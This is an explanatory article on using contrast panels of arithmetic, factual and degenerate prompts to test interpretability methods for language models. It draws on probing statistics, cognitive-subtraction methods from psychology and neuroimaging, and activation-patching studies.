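# Contrast panels in interpretability: testing a method on mathematical reasoning, factual recall and degenerate prompts

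## What a contrast panel is and what it is used for

A contrast panel is a small set of text inputs, chosen to be of different kinds, on which researchers test methods for looking inside a language model. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives, which is called the prompt. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the model between the prompt and the continuation, and an interpretability method turns that activity into something a person can inspect, such as a number, a picture or a label. The usual panel contains mathematical problems, factual questions and degenerate prompts, which are inputs with little or no meaning to process, such as one word repeated. Researchers run the method on all three and compare the results. The degeneracy probe is the part of the test that uses degenerate prompts to check that the method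 gives a recognisably different and well-defined result when there is almost nothing to process. "Contrast panel" and "degeneracy probe" are descriptive names. Papers that use the design instead use the terms contrastive datasets, control conditions or localizers, which are contrasts for finding the parts of a model that respond to a task.

### How a language model processes a prompt

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, and Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write what one layer of a transformer does, with some details left out, as

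$$h^{(l)}(x_i) = h^{(l-1)}(x_i) + a^{(l)}(x_i) + m^{(l)}(x_i)$$

Here $h^{(l)}(x_i)$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from the attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Each layer adds these two terms to the vector it receives. In "What is the capital of Peru?", the vector for the question mark starts out the same as for any other question mark, but a few layers later it can carry information about Peru.

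After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a next-token probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ideally, "Lima" gets a high probability. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Even a small model produces so many numbers that researchers have to choose which to read. Qwen3-0.6B, which Nabi (2026) studied in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token prompt produces 286,720 unlabeled numbers. Nabi reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, as do Hong and colleagues. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) uses the hidden states of every prompt token but no generated tokens, so that the length and correctness of the answer cannot influence the measurement. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not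 Topic* (2026) instead uses the tokens of the solution that the model writes. In a panel, two methods may therefore disagree about the same prompts simply because they read different tokens.

### What an interpretability method produces

Some methods produce a score, such as prompt entropy, which *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computes for each layer. Prompt entropy measures how widely the tokens of a single prompt spread out in the space of hidden states. If four tokens all had the same hidden state, the entropy would be 0. If their hidden states had equal length and were at right angles to each other, it would be the logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

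Other methods produce a direction, a vector along which the hidden states of two kinds of prompt differ. Hong and colleagues use the mean-difference direction, which is the average hidden state over many questions that call for reasoning minus the average over many questions that call for memory. A method can also return a set of features, which are directions that a person or another model labels from the texts that activate them most. Or it can return a graph, often called a circuit, whose nodes are components of the network, such as single MLPs, and whose edges mark which components pass on information that matters for some task.

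For an ordinary language model, no one can look up the correct direction or graph to check a method's output against. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the exceptions, which are networks that people write by hand, compile from a simple program or train to follow a prescribed structure. A sensible-looking output is also weak evidence that the method is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment on BERT, an older language model, with its weights (the numbers that training normally sets) left random, so that the network had learned nothing. A simple classifier reading the network's internal activity still predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with what the paper calls nontrivial accuracy.

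Researchers can use a contrast panel to test an interpretability method without knowing the correct output for any single prompt. They may still be fairly confident that two prompts call for different processing, in which case a method meant to show processing should give different outputs for them.

### Three prompts and what each contributes

The mathematical category contains prompts that researchers think need computation, such as "What is (5+2)*3?" The prompt does not contain 21, so to calculate the answer a model has to form 7 and then multiply by 3. However, the model may have seen the sum before and not need to calculate it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 can answer the next from familiarity with the pattern.

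By contrast, a model can't work out the answer to "What is the capital of Peru?" from the words of the question. It must have stored the fact during training, so the prompt is thought to need retrieval. Hong and colleagues illustrate their two groups of questions with nearly the same pair, the sum above and a question about the capital of the USA. Nabi uses "factual recall" only as an operational label for a category of task, because a model may answer a factual question through retrieval, general knowledge or reasoning.

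The degenerate prompt "the the the the" contains no question, fact or sum, but the model processes it like any other input, passing the tokens through every layer and producing next-token probabilities. It gives the method a case with almost nothing to find. It can also expose a measure that breaks down. For example, Skean and colleagues measure how sharply the path from one token's hidden state to the next turns. If neighbouring hidden states are identical, the steps between them have length zero, so the formula divides by zero and the angle is undefined.

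One prompt per category can illustrate the idea but is far too few to test anything. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) uses 30 questions of each of its two kinds, and Nabi uses 200. Most studies also leave out one of the three categories. For instance, *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reads hidden states during factual questions, questions with hints and multiplication, but includes no meaningless text. *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) comes closer to the full panel, with general text, mathematics and prompts with shuffled tokens.

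If a method gives the same output on all three prompts, it is insensitive to the differences it should show, at least at the layer and token where the researcher applied it. If the outputs for the sum and the capital are similar and only the output for the repeated word differs, the method may detect whether a text means anything, but there is no sign that it distinguishes computation from retrieval.

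If all three outputs differ, the method has passed an easy first test. A rule that labels a prompt mathematical if it contains a digit, factual if it contains a question mark but no digit, and degenerate otherwise also sorts the three examples correctly, without using a model.

### Linear probes, held-out accuracy and AUROC

To go beyond three examples, researchers need to measure how well a method's output separates the categories. The most common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that works on hidden states. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it to study what the individual layers of a network contribute. To choose between two categories, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight, adds the results and a constant, and assigns the prompt to a category based on whether the total exceeds a threshold.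 The researcher fits the weights on prompts whose category is already known. A probe can be used as an interpretability method itself or to evaluate the vectors that another method produces.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high probe accuracy means that the hidden states contain information about the property, while low accuracy means either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. The researcher also has to define the property beforehand, a limit that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats as inherent in the approach. For example, a probe with the labels "mathematical" and "factual" cannot show that the model divides the prompts in some third way.

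Accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe puts in the right category. It means little on the prompts used to fit the probe. Nabi's probe had 1,024 weights for 400 prompts, and a linear probe with that many weights can nearly always fit any set of labels, even random ones. Nabi therefore measured held-out accuracy, the accuracy on prompts not used in the fitting, by fitting the probe on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and rotating the parts. At the best layer, held-out accuracy was 0.9975, or 399 of 400 prompts. With randomly assigned labels, it fell to 0.4875, which is about what guessing gives.

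Accuracy also depends on the choice of threshold. AUROC avoids this by using only the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen item of one class scores above a randomly chosen item of the other. If three mathematical prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three factual prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine ways to pair a mathematical prompt with a factual one. The mathematical prompt scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1.0 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means chance. Since AUROC compares two classes at a time, a panel of three categories needs three comparisons.

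### Four claims of rising strength

Reports of a successful contrast can assert quite different things, and the evidence for a modest assertion often ends up supporting a bolder one. It helps to keep four claims apart:

1. The method's outputs differ between the categories.
2. The outputs suffice to sort new prompts into their categories.
3. The sorting follows the process that the prompts call for, and not their surface.
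4. The model uses what the method measured.

A difference in outputs is the easiest of these to establish. Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small research model, dropped sharply as they raised the share of repeated tokens in the prompt. This result doesn't establish how often prompt entropy would correctly classify a single unseen prompt, because averages can differ even when the individual values overlap a great deal.

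Nabi's held-out result shows that the model's hidden states can be used to separate the two groups of tasks, with an AUROC of 1.00 at the best layers. But a classifier that Nabi trained only on the prompts' vocabulary reached 0.991, because mathematical problems and trivia questions use different words. The hidden-state result is therefore equally compatible with a difference in processing and a difference in wording, and Nabi claims only that the two groups are separable.

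*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows how wrong it can be to infer a model's internal process from how a method sorts prompts. The probes were supposed to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. The researchers rewrote prompts from ordinary use in the format of a benchmark, for example as multiple-choice questions. The standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, so it had picked up the format. When the researchers trained a probe on data in which format and purpose varied independently, the error fell to 7.2%. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* includes a similar requirement that its groupings of mathematical solutions respond more to a prompt that changes the approach than to one that only rephrases the problem.

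Even when a probe reads the right property, that property may have no effect on the model's answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama-3.2-1B how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten. The model answered 8, but linear probes recovered the number of repeated words from the hidden states almost perfectly at every layer after the input. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to one MLP near the end of the network, and switching that MLP off changed the output. The probes may have read the length of the text instead of the count, because the two rise together in these prompts. Either way, the hidden states contained enough information for the right answer, but that information did not reach the output. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probing should only generate hypotheses about what a model uses, which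 interventions then have to confirm.

In such interventions, researchers change the model's internal activity and record how its behaviour changes. Hong and colleagues added their reasoning direction to the hidden states of Llama-3-8B, at a strength they had tuned on separate questions, and accuracy on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, rose from 24.2% to 33.5%. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* tests the contrast more directly. Disabling the components associated with recall sharply reduced accuracy on factual questions but not on reasoning questions, and disabling those associated with reasoning had the opposite effect. This is limited evidence, since the study used only 30 questions of each kind and linguistics puzzles as the reasoning task, but it suggests that the model uses these components, which sorting alone cannot show.

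## The inference from a contrast to a process

A researcher runs a method on sums and on trivia questions, gets different outputs and concludes that the method detects computation. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The categories differ in the process named, in this case computation.
2. They differ in nothing else that the method can read.
3. The difference in output is larger than chance or an untrained network would give.
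4. The model uses what the method measured.

If all four are true, it is reasonable to conclude that the method detects the process. If one of them is false, the conclusion depends on which one.

The model may have memorised the answers to the sums. If so, both sets of prompts call for retrieval, and the categories do not differ in the named process. A sound method will then give the same output on both, and a researcher who trusts the panel will wrongly reject the method. If the outputs differ anyway, something else about the prompts must be causing the difference, so the premise that nothing else differs is also false.

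That premise can also fail on its own. Even if sums require computation, a method that responds only to their digits will separate them from trivia, including when it is tested on new sums. The model may even use the difference, but the researcher has no reason to prefer "computation" to "digits" as the explanation. Nabi's study has this problem, since vocabulary alone was nearly enough to separate its tasks.

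Because a model contains so many numbers, many of them can separate two kinds of prompt by chance. With three sums and three trivia questions, an irrelevant number has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking all of one kind above all of the other. Qwen3-0.6B has 28,672 numbers for the last token across its 28 layers, so about 2,900 of them should separate the six prompts perfectly by chance. Testing new prompts would rule out most of these, but it would not rule out a difference that also appears in an untrained network, which turns different tokens into different vectors without having learned any arithmetic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares this problem to finding emotional responses in the brain scan of a dead fish.

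If only the last premise is false, the hidden states carry information about the computation, but the answer does not depend on that information. The researcher can still use the method to sort prompts by the process they require, but not to explain how the model reaches its answers.

### Subtraction and pure insertion

Psychologists used this argument long before language models existed. In *The speed of mental processes* (1868), the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders set out to time mental operations that he could not observe directly. According to Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders*, one person uttered a syllable and another repeated it as quickly as possible, while a rotating cylinder recorded both sounds beside the trace of a tuning fork that vibrated 261 times a second. Donders counted the vibrations between the two sounds, so 52 vibrations meant a reaction time of about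 0.2 seconds.

Donders compared three kinds of task, which Hanover College's *Reaction Time*, a set of teaching notes, labels a, b and c. In task a, the stimulus and the response are always the same. In task c, several stimuli can occur but only one calls for a response, so the person has to identify the stimulus. In task b, every stimulus has its own response, so the person has to identify the stimulus and select a response. If the times were 200 milliseconds for a, 240 for c and 290 for b (invented numbers), identification would take 240 − 200 = 40 milliseconds and selection 290 − 240 = 50. Computing the mean-difference direction applies the same subtraction to vectors.

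The subtraction gives the right answer only if everything else in task c takes exactly as long as it does in task a. Psychologists call the assumption that adding a process leaves the others unchanged pure insertion. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) quotes Donders's own doubts about it. He wrote that if someone enters a room through one door and later through another to do something there, they are unlikely to take equally long to leave through a third.

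*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) argues that pure insertion does not hold for the way the brain carries out mental processes, and that researchers should test it instead of assuming it. They can do this with a factorial design, which includes every combination of two processes. The paper's example is naming an object, which requires recognising the object and retrieving the sound of its name. The following invented numbers for the activity of one brain region show the pattern:

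| | No name retrieved | Name retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| No object recognised | 10 | 10 |
| Object recognised | 14 | 20 |

Someone who compares only the two cells in the bottom row finds a difference of 6 and concludes that the region retrieves names. In the top row, however, retrieving a name makes no difference. The 6 is an interaction, an effect that one process has only when the other is present. The researchers found such an interaction in the inferotemporal cortex, a region toward the underside of the brain. They took it to mean that the region contributes to retrieving names, but only while a person is naming objects.

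In "What is (5+2)\*3?", having to multiply by 3 may change how the model handles the addition. If it does, subtracting the activity for "What is 5+2?" will not isolate the multiplication.

Price and Friston (1997) propose a method called cognitive conjunction to avoid the assumption. They take several pairs of tasks, where the tasks in each pair differ only in the process of interest, and look for activity common to all the pairs. In their study, some regions responded whether people named words, objects, letters or colours. A panel could do the same by comparing sums with controls in several formats, such as digits, words and a story, and keeping only what recurs across formats.

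Researchers disagree about how badly pure insertion fails in practice. According to Case Western Reserve University, the cognitive scientist Anthony Jack thinks study after study has contradicted the idea that activation reflects only the processes a task adds. By contrast, *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?*, a study of a patient with a very selective memory deficit, concludes that subtraction works for short-term memory for speech sounds, but leaves open whether it works for meaning. The assumption probably has to be justified separately for each task, and no one has yet justified it for comparing arithmetic with trivia.

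### Functional localizers and their controls

Brain imaging researchers turned subtraction into a standard tool called the functional localizer, a short contrast run on each person to find the regions that respond to some kind of processing before studying those regions in other experiments. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, built one for language. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to scan people reading sentences such as "THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG" and lists of pronounceable nonwords such as "BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S". The contrast picked out 13 candidate regions, each present in at least 80% of the participants.

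Earlier clinical studies had used much broader contrasts, such as reading a short text against looking at a cross on a blank screen. Fedorenko and colleagues rejected these because a person who reads also sees letters, moves their eyes and pays attention, so the contrast probably picks up regions that have nothing to do with language. Reading a list of nonwords still involves most of this, as well as sounding out syllables, and the two conditions even share small words such as "the". They differ mainly in meaning, both of the individual words and of the text as a whole.

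The matching left one rival explanation, that people pay more attention to sentences because they are more interesting than nonsense. In a further experiment, Fedorenko and colleagues showed a word or nonword after each string and asked whether it had just appeared. This task was harder for nonword lists, where people answered correctly 85.5% of the time and took 795 milliseconds, compared with 98.4% and 716 milliseconds for sentences. Sentences still produced the stronger response in similar places, so extra effort or attention is a poor explanation for it.

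Researchers choosing a localizer have to trade signal strength against specificity. Fedorenko and colleagues also included scrambled real words, which have meaning without sentence structure, and "jabberwocky" sentences, which have structure without meaningful content words. Comparing either condition with the nonword lists changed fewer things at once than the main contrast did, but the activations in individual people were substantially weaker and highly variable.

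A panel of arithmetic, trivia and repeated tokens is at the strong end of that trade-off. The repeated tokens are like the cross on the blank screen because they remove the question, the grammar, the variety of words and the meaning all at once. Arithmetic and trivia prompts both require an answer, but they differ in vocabulary, in digits and symbols, often in length, and in whether the answer is a number or a name.

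Arithmetic and trivia prompts also differ in more than one process. *Mind the gap*, a paper on creativity research, makes the same criticism of studies that compare solving a problem by sudden insight with solving it by analysis, because the two differ in several mental operations at once. Arithmetic involves computation and trivia involves retrieval, so if a score is 5 points higher on arithmetic, computation may have raised the arithmetic score by 5 or retrieval may have lowered the trivia score by 5. The repeated tokens help a little, since they show which of the two scores differs from the score on near-empty input, but only if that input is a fair baseline for both.

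Researchers who apply localizers to language models have mostly kept the tighter style of control. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) compares hard addition and subtraction problems to easy ones, so both conditions consist of arithmetic. To find units involved in reasoning about other minds, it compares stories about a person with a false belief to stories about a photograph that has become false. The reader must track a description that no longer fits the world in both kinds of story, but somebody believes that description only in the first.

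### Reverse inference

All four premises can hold for a panel and the method can still give misleading results on a new text. With the panel, the researcher already knows which process each prompt calls for, but in later use the researcher has to infer the process from the output. Brain researchers call this reverse inference when they conclude from activity in a region that a person was engaged in a particular mental process. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) points out that this inference is not deductively valid, since a different process could have produced the same activity.

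It can still be evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Let $C$ mean that a prompt calls for multi-step computation and $H$ that the method gives it a high score:

$$P(C \mid H) = \frac{P(H \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(H \mid C)\,P(C) + P(H \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

In an invented example, the method gives a high score to 90% of prompts that call for computation and, in the panel, to only 5% of the others. In everyday use, 20% of prompts call for computation. If the 5% rate holds in everyday use too, then out of 1,000 prompts the method gives a high score to 180 that call for computation and 40 that do not. The probability that a high-scoring prompt calls for computation is then 180/220, or 82%.

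But the 5% came from trivia and repeated tokens. People also give models contracts, recipes, poems and complaints, and the method may give many of these a high score because they are long or have unusual vocabulary. If it does so for 60% of the prompts that need no computation, there are 480 false alarms beside the same 180 hits. The probability then falls to 180/660, or 27%, hardly better than the 20% the researcher started with, even though the method's results on the panel haven't changed. A signal that appears in many tasks is weak evidence for any one of them, and the researcher can't tell from a panel of three categories how many other tasks share it.

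Poldrack made the calculation with real data for a part of the frontal lobe near Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. In a database of brain-imaging results, the region was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8%). Activity there would therefore raise the probability of language processing from a starting value of 50% to 69%. This multiplies the odds by 2.3, which counts as weak evidence under a common convention. The factor was 4.5 for a smaller region and 1.7 for a larger one, so it helps to look at a small region. These figures depend on how the database classifies experiments, and Poldrack considered its categories coarse.

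The fairly simple but tedious remedy for a panel is to add many more kinds of text that should not require the process and count how often the method responds to them.

A researcher can also ask a question that does not require naming the process. In a companion article, Henson (2006) describes forward inference, which uses qualitatively different patterns of brain activity to decide between competing theories. For a panel, the competing theories might be that sums and trivia require the same processing or different processing.

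### Single and double dissociation

Sums may be harder for a model than capitals. A higher score on sums could then measure difficulty, regardless of which process the model uses. Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage to learn how the mind is organised, face the same objection when a patient does much worse on one task than on another, a pattern they call a single dissociation. A patient who can no longer add but can still name capitals might have lost a system for arithmetic. Or both tasks might depend on one system that now works at half its capacity, which is enough for naming capitals but not for adding.

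A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. Suppose patient A gets 40% of sums and 90% of capitals right, and patient B gets 90% of sums and 40% of capitals right. If both tasks used the same system and sums demanded more of it, damage that impaired B's capitals should have impaired B's sums as well. No single ranking of the tasks by difficulty fits both patients.

Researchers create the damage in a language model by disabling components, and *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* reported such a crossover between factual questions and linguistics puzzles. A panel that only records outputs gives weaker evidence. If one score is higher on sums, the difference might reflect difficulty, but two scores with opposite patterns would be harder to explain that way.

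Even a double dissociation does not prove that two tasks use separate machinery. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, considers tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. A model might process sums and capitals with the same components, except for one MLP that only the sums need and another that only the capitals need. Disabling each of these MLPs in turn would produce a perfect crossover, even though the tasks share nearly all their processing. The crossover would show only that the tasks differ somewhere.

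### From brains to language models

In practice, a model is much easier to measure than a brain. Fedorenko and colleagues measured blood oxygen in blocks of about 3 by 3 by 4 millimetres, once every two seconds. After the first four participants had trouble staying awake, the researchers asked the rest to press a button after each item. A researcher with a model's weights can record every number in every layer, and the same prompt gives the same numbers on the next run, apart from small rounding differences.

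The researcher can also change any of those numbers, see what happens to the answer and put them back. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that such causal evidence is hard to get in humans, where it has to come from accidents such as brain damage or from fairly coarse magnetic stimulation. The premise that the system uses what was measured is therefore much easier to test in a model.

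The test can still give a misleading result. Hanna and colleagues warn that setting a component's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a wrong answer afterwards may reflect that state and not the loss of the component. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, disabling a component that matters may also change nothing, because another pathway does the same job. Jamaa and colleagues disabled the units their localizers had selected and found that a unit that responds strongly in a contrast need not be one the task depends on.

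Being able to inspect every component of a model also does not settle what counts as a dissociation, because the answer can depend on the measure. Hanna and colleagues searched five models for the circuits behind five tasks of linguistic form, such as grammar, and five tasks that need reasoning or knowledge. The circuits for the two groups overlapped little, which looks like the separation between language and thought that many neuroscientists report in the brain. But the circuits for linguistic form hardly overlapped with one another, so there was no sign of a single language network. When the researchers instead tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task, circuits did better on tasks from their own group.

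Donders's measure, reaction time, has no direct equivalent in a standard transformer, which passes every token through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. Pure insertion, the assumption that a process can be added without changing the others, can mislead in a new way because transformer layers work by addition, which makes subtraction look safe. But what a layer adds depends on the vector it receives, so a process in an early layer can alter everything that later layers do.

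Matching probably matters more for models than for people. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) started with stories that had worked as localizers in brain scanners and had another language model write 100 new ones for each condition. They did this partly because the original stories might have been in the models' training data, and partly because superficial differences between target and control stories may affect a language model more than a human reader.

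## Whether mathematical reasoning and factual recall are two processes

To infer a process from a contrast between categories of prompts, researchers must assume that the categories differ in that process. For sums and trivia, they often base this assumption on how the questions look. To check it, they need definitions of reasoning and recall precise enough to apply to a single prompt, and a way to find out which definition the prompt fits in a particular model.

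### Reasoning, recall and memorisation

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in the input and the concepts in the output, by way of intermediate concepts. They describe the search as a series of states:

$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \ldots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $s_t$ is what the system has worked out after step $t$, and $f_t$ is the operation it chooses for that step. The system stops at the first state $s_k$ that passes the goal test, $H(x, s_k) = 1$. In a search, both the next operation and the stopping point depend on the results so far. To find the smallest prime factor of 91, a person might try 2, 3 and 5 and stop at 7. For 94 they would stop at 2.

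"What is (5+2)\*3?" is not a search in this sense, because anyone can list the two steps before starting. A transformer can fit a short, fixed series of steps into its layers. But Nwadike and colleagues argue that, because the number of layers is fixed, it can't in general carry out a search of unlimited length while producing one token. To do that, it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back. A method that reads only the prompt therefore captures at most the work that fits into one pass through the layers. "Computation" is a safer word for this work than "reasoning". It means that the model forms an intermediate result that is not in the prompt, such as the 7 in the example, and uses it for the answer.

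Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to reproduce a sequence of tokens almost exactly, which usually fails if the wording changes more than slightly. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested for memorisation by giving a model 64 tokens from a document in its training data and checking whether it predicted the next 48 exactly.

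Recall means producing a stored fact, however the question is worded. Merullo and colleagues point out that "Paris is the capital of France" is like memorised text because the model must have learned that specific piece of information, but also like general knowledge because the model can use the fact in sentences it has never seen. Nwadike and colleagues would call this comprehension, their term for associations that hold under paraphrase. Recall can still fail when the question is reversed. A model may be able to name a person's mother but not, given the mother, name her child.

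### Four ways to label a prompt

The easiest way to label a prompt is by the dataset it comes from. Questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, become "mathematical", and questions from TriviaQA become "factual". But a dataset rarely contains only one kind of question. For example, developers often present MMLU, a broad exam-style test, as a test of reasoning, but one of its questions requires a model to recall, rather than derive, the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof.

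A single question can also need both processes. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2 kg block on a spring, pulled 0.10 metres from rest and released. To find its top speed, a solver has to retrieve the law of energy conservation, work out how the block will move, calculate the speed and check the units. Labelling this question as only reasoning or only recall would leave out part of what it needs. Bai and colleagues therefore collected questions meant to need a single skill and removed by hand those that mixed several. Another drawback of dataset labels is that each source has its own format and vocabulary.

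Instead of trusting the source, a researcher can use another language model as a judge to rate how much reasoning each question needs, as Hong and colleagues did with graded scores. A good judge would catch the MMLU question about the fallacy. But the judge is given only the question, so its rating at best estimates how much reasoning the question would take for someone who had never seen it. The rating doesn't depend on whether the model under study has stored the answer, so it would be the same for two models with very different training data. If the ratings are based on digits or length, they will also introduce a confound into the panel.

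Another approach is to change the question and see whether the model still answers correctly. If a model answers "What is 17 + 26?" but fails on "Add 26 to 17", it probably depended on the exact text. However, a model can answer a reworded question correctly either by recalling a stored fact or by computing the answer, so rewording doesn't distinguish the two. Changing the numbers is a better test, because 17 + 27 needs a new answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite a study that replaced the fixed questions of GSM8K with many controlled variants, to make memorised questions less useful.

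A model may pass this test without computing the answer because it has seen thousands of similar problems, and a model that does compute may fail because the new numbers are harder. The test also has no equivalent for factual recall. Replacing 26 with 27 changes only the input to the same operation, but after replacing Peru with Chile, the model needs a different stored fact.

The most direct method is to trace the computation. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, the researchers had three models multiply two-digit numbers by writing out two partial products and adding them. For 23 × 47, these are 161 and 920, which make 1,081. They then changed one partial product by between 1 and 9 and let the model continue. If 920 became 925 and the model wrote 1,086, it was using the partial products. If the total didn't shift to match a change in either partial product, they labelled the item direct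 recall.

They trained a linear probe on these labels and applied it to new multiplications. The probe classified Qwen3-8B as using the partial products in about 66% of cases, Gemma2-9B in 60% and Llama-3.1-8B in 38%. All three models had the same instructions to write out the steps, so the right label depends on the model as well as the prompt.

Tracing also produces errors. The probes' accuracy on held-out items ranged from 0.83 to 0.91 across the study's tasks. "Direct recall" was also a leftover category, so it would have included cases where the model used the 925 but made a mistake in the addition. If a researcher labels prompts with a probe and then tests a method that reads the same hidden states, the two may agree because both pick up the same confound. The labels from changing the partial products avoid this problem because they depend on the model's answer.

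### Hard cases

"2 + 2 =" looks like arithmetic, but it occurs so often in ordinary text that a model could have stored the answer like any other fact. Rewording the prompt doesn't show whether it has, and changing the numbers tests a different sum. The model might also do both at once, with a stored answer and a computed one supporting the same token. It is easier to avoid the problem by picking a sum at random from the 500,500 ways to add two non-negative whole numbers and get a result below 1,000, because such a sum is much less likely to be a familiar phrase.

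"Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?" is a factual question, but answering it seems to take two steps, from Hailey Bieber to Justin Bieber, then to Pattie Mallette. It would count as recall by its dataset label, but a judge might rate it as reasoning. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* used a probe to look for the intermediate person in the hidden states on questions like this. The probe found that person in only 30% of questions for Llama-3.1-8B, 16% for Gemma2-9B and 11% for Qwen3-8B. In 32% to 54% of cases, the model's written reasoning named an intermediate person whom the probe had not found.

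The researchers take this as a sign that the models often reach the answer by a shortcut, such as a direct association between Hailey Bieber and Pattie Mallette. That is plausible, but only 20% to 33% of the answers were correct, and many of the errors may have occurred because the models had not learned who the spouse was. The probe also covered only two positions in the text. Two-hop questions are best treated as a separate category, which is useful because they have steps but no digits.

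A famous competition problem is also hard to label as reasoning or recall, because the model may have seen both the problem and its solution in training. This affects past problems from the AIME, an American school competition, which are a common test of mathematical reasoning. Even a worked solution is weak evidence of computation, since the model may have memorised the steps. If the numbers in the problem are changed and the model still gives the old answer, that strongly suggests memorisation. If it gives the correct new answer, it hasn't copied the old one, but it may still be following a familiar pattern. A different wrong answer leaves the question open.

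Sums that a model gets wrong may not belong in the mathematical category. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. They had already identified neurons (single numbers inside the MLPs) that help with particular kinds of sums. On average, the failed sums had more of these neurons associated with them, but together the neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. This suggests that the model often uses the same process when it gets a sum wrong as when it gets one right.

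Many researchers keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, as Nikankin and colleagues did when they looked for the relevant components. This reduces noise but can change what the panel compares. If a model gets 95% of the capitals and 40% of the sums right, the remaining sums will be mostly easy ones, which the model is also most likely to have memorized. Reporting results separately for correct and incorrect prompts avoids hiding this.

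### Evidence that the two differ

Early evidence for a real difference came from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They studied GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, using a technique now usually called activation patching. They ran the model on one question, such as "How much is 11 plus 7?", and stored the output of one component. They then ran it on the same question with different numbers, inserted the stored output and measured how far the model's answer moved toward the answer to the first question:

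$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

$P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the insertion, and $r$ and $r'$ are the answers to the first and second questions. If the insertion raises the probability of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of $r'$ from 0.6 to 0.2, both fractions and the indirect effect (IE) equal 2.

Stolfo and colleagues then calculated what share of the total effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic scale, came from MLPs in the later half of the network at the last token. The share was 40.2% for arithmetic and 4.2% for factual questions. For factual questions, most of the effect came from early MLPs at the word the question was about, such as "Paris".

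Two controls make this more convincing. In the first, the researchers asked questions like "Paul has 4 apples and 7 pens. How many pens does Paul have?", where the model only has to copy a number. The share was 8.7%, so the late MLPs aren't just responding to the need to produce a number. In the second, the researchers paired sums with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The share fell to 4.4%, as it should if these MLPs carry the result and not the numbers being added.

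They ranked the 4,096 output neurons of one late MLP by their effect on each task and compared the top 400. Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in number words shared 50% of these neurons. Arithmetic and factual questions shared 9% to 10%, the overlap expected from two random rankings. The comparison covers only one layer and ignores the size of each effect, but together with the difference in location it is good evidence that GPT-J handled the two kinds of question differently.

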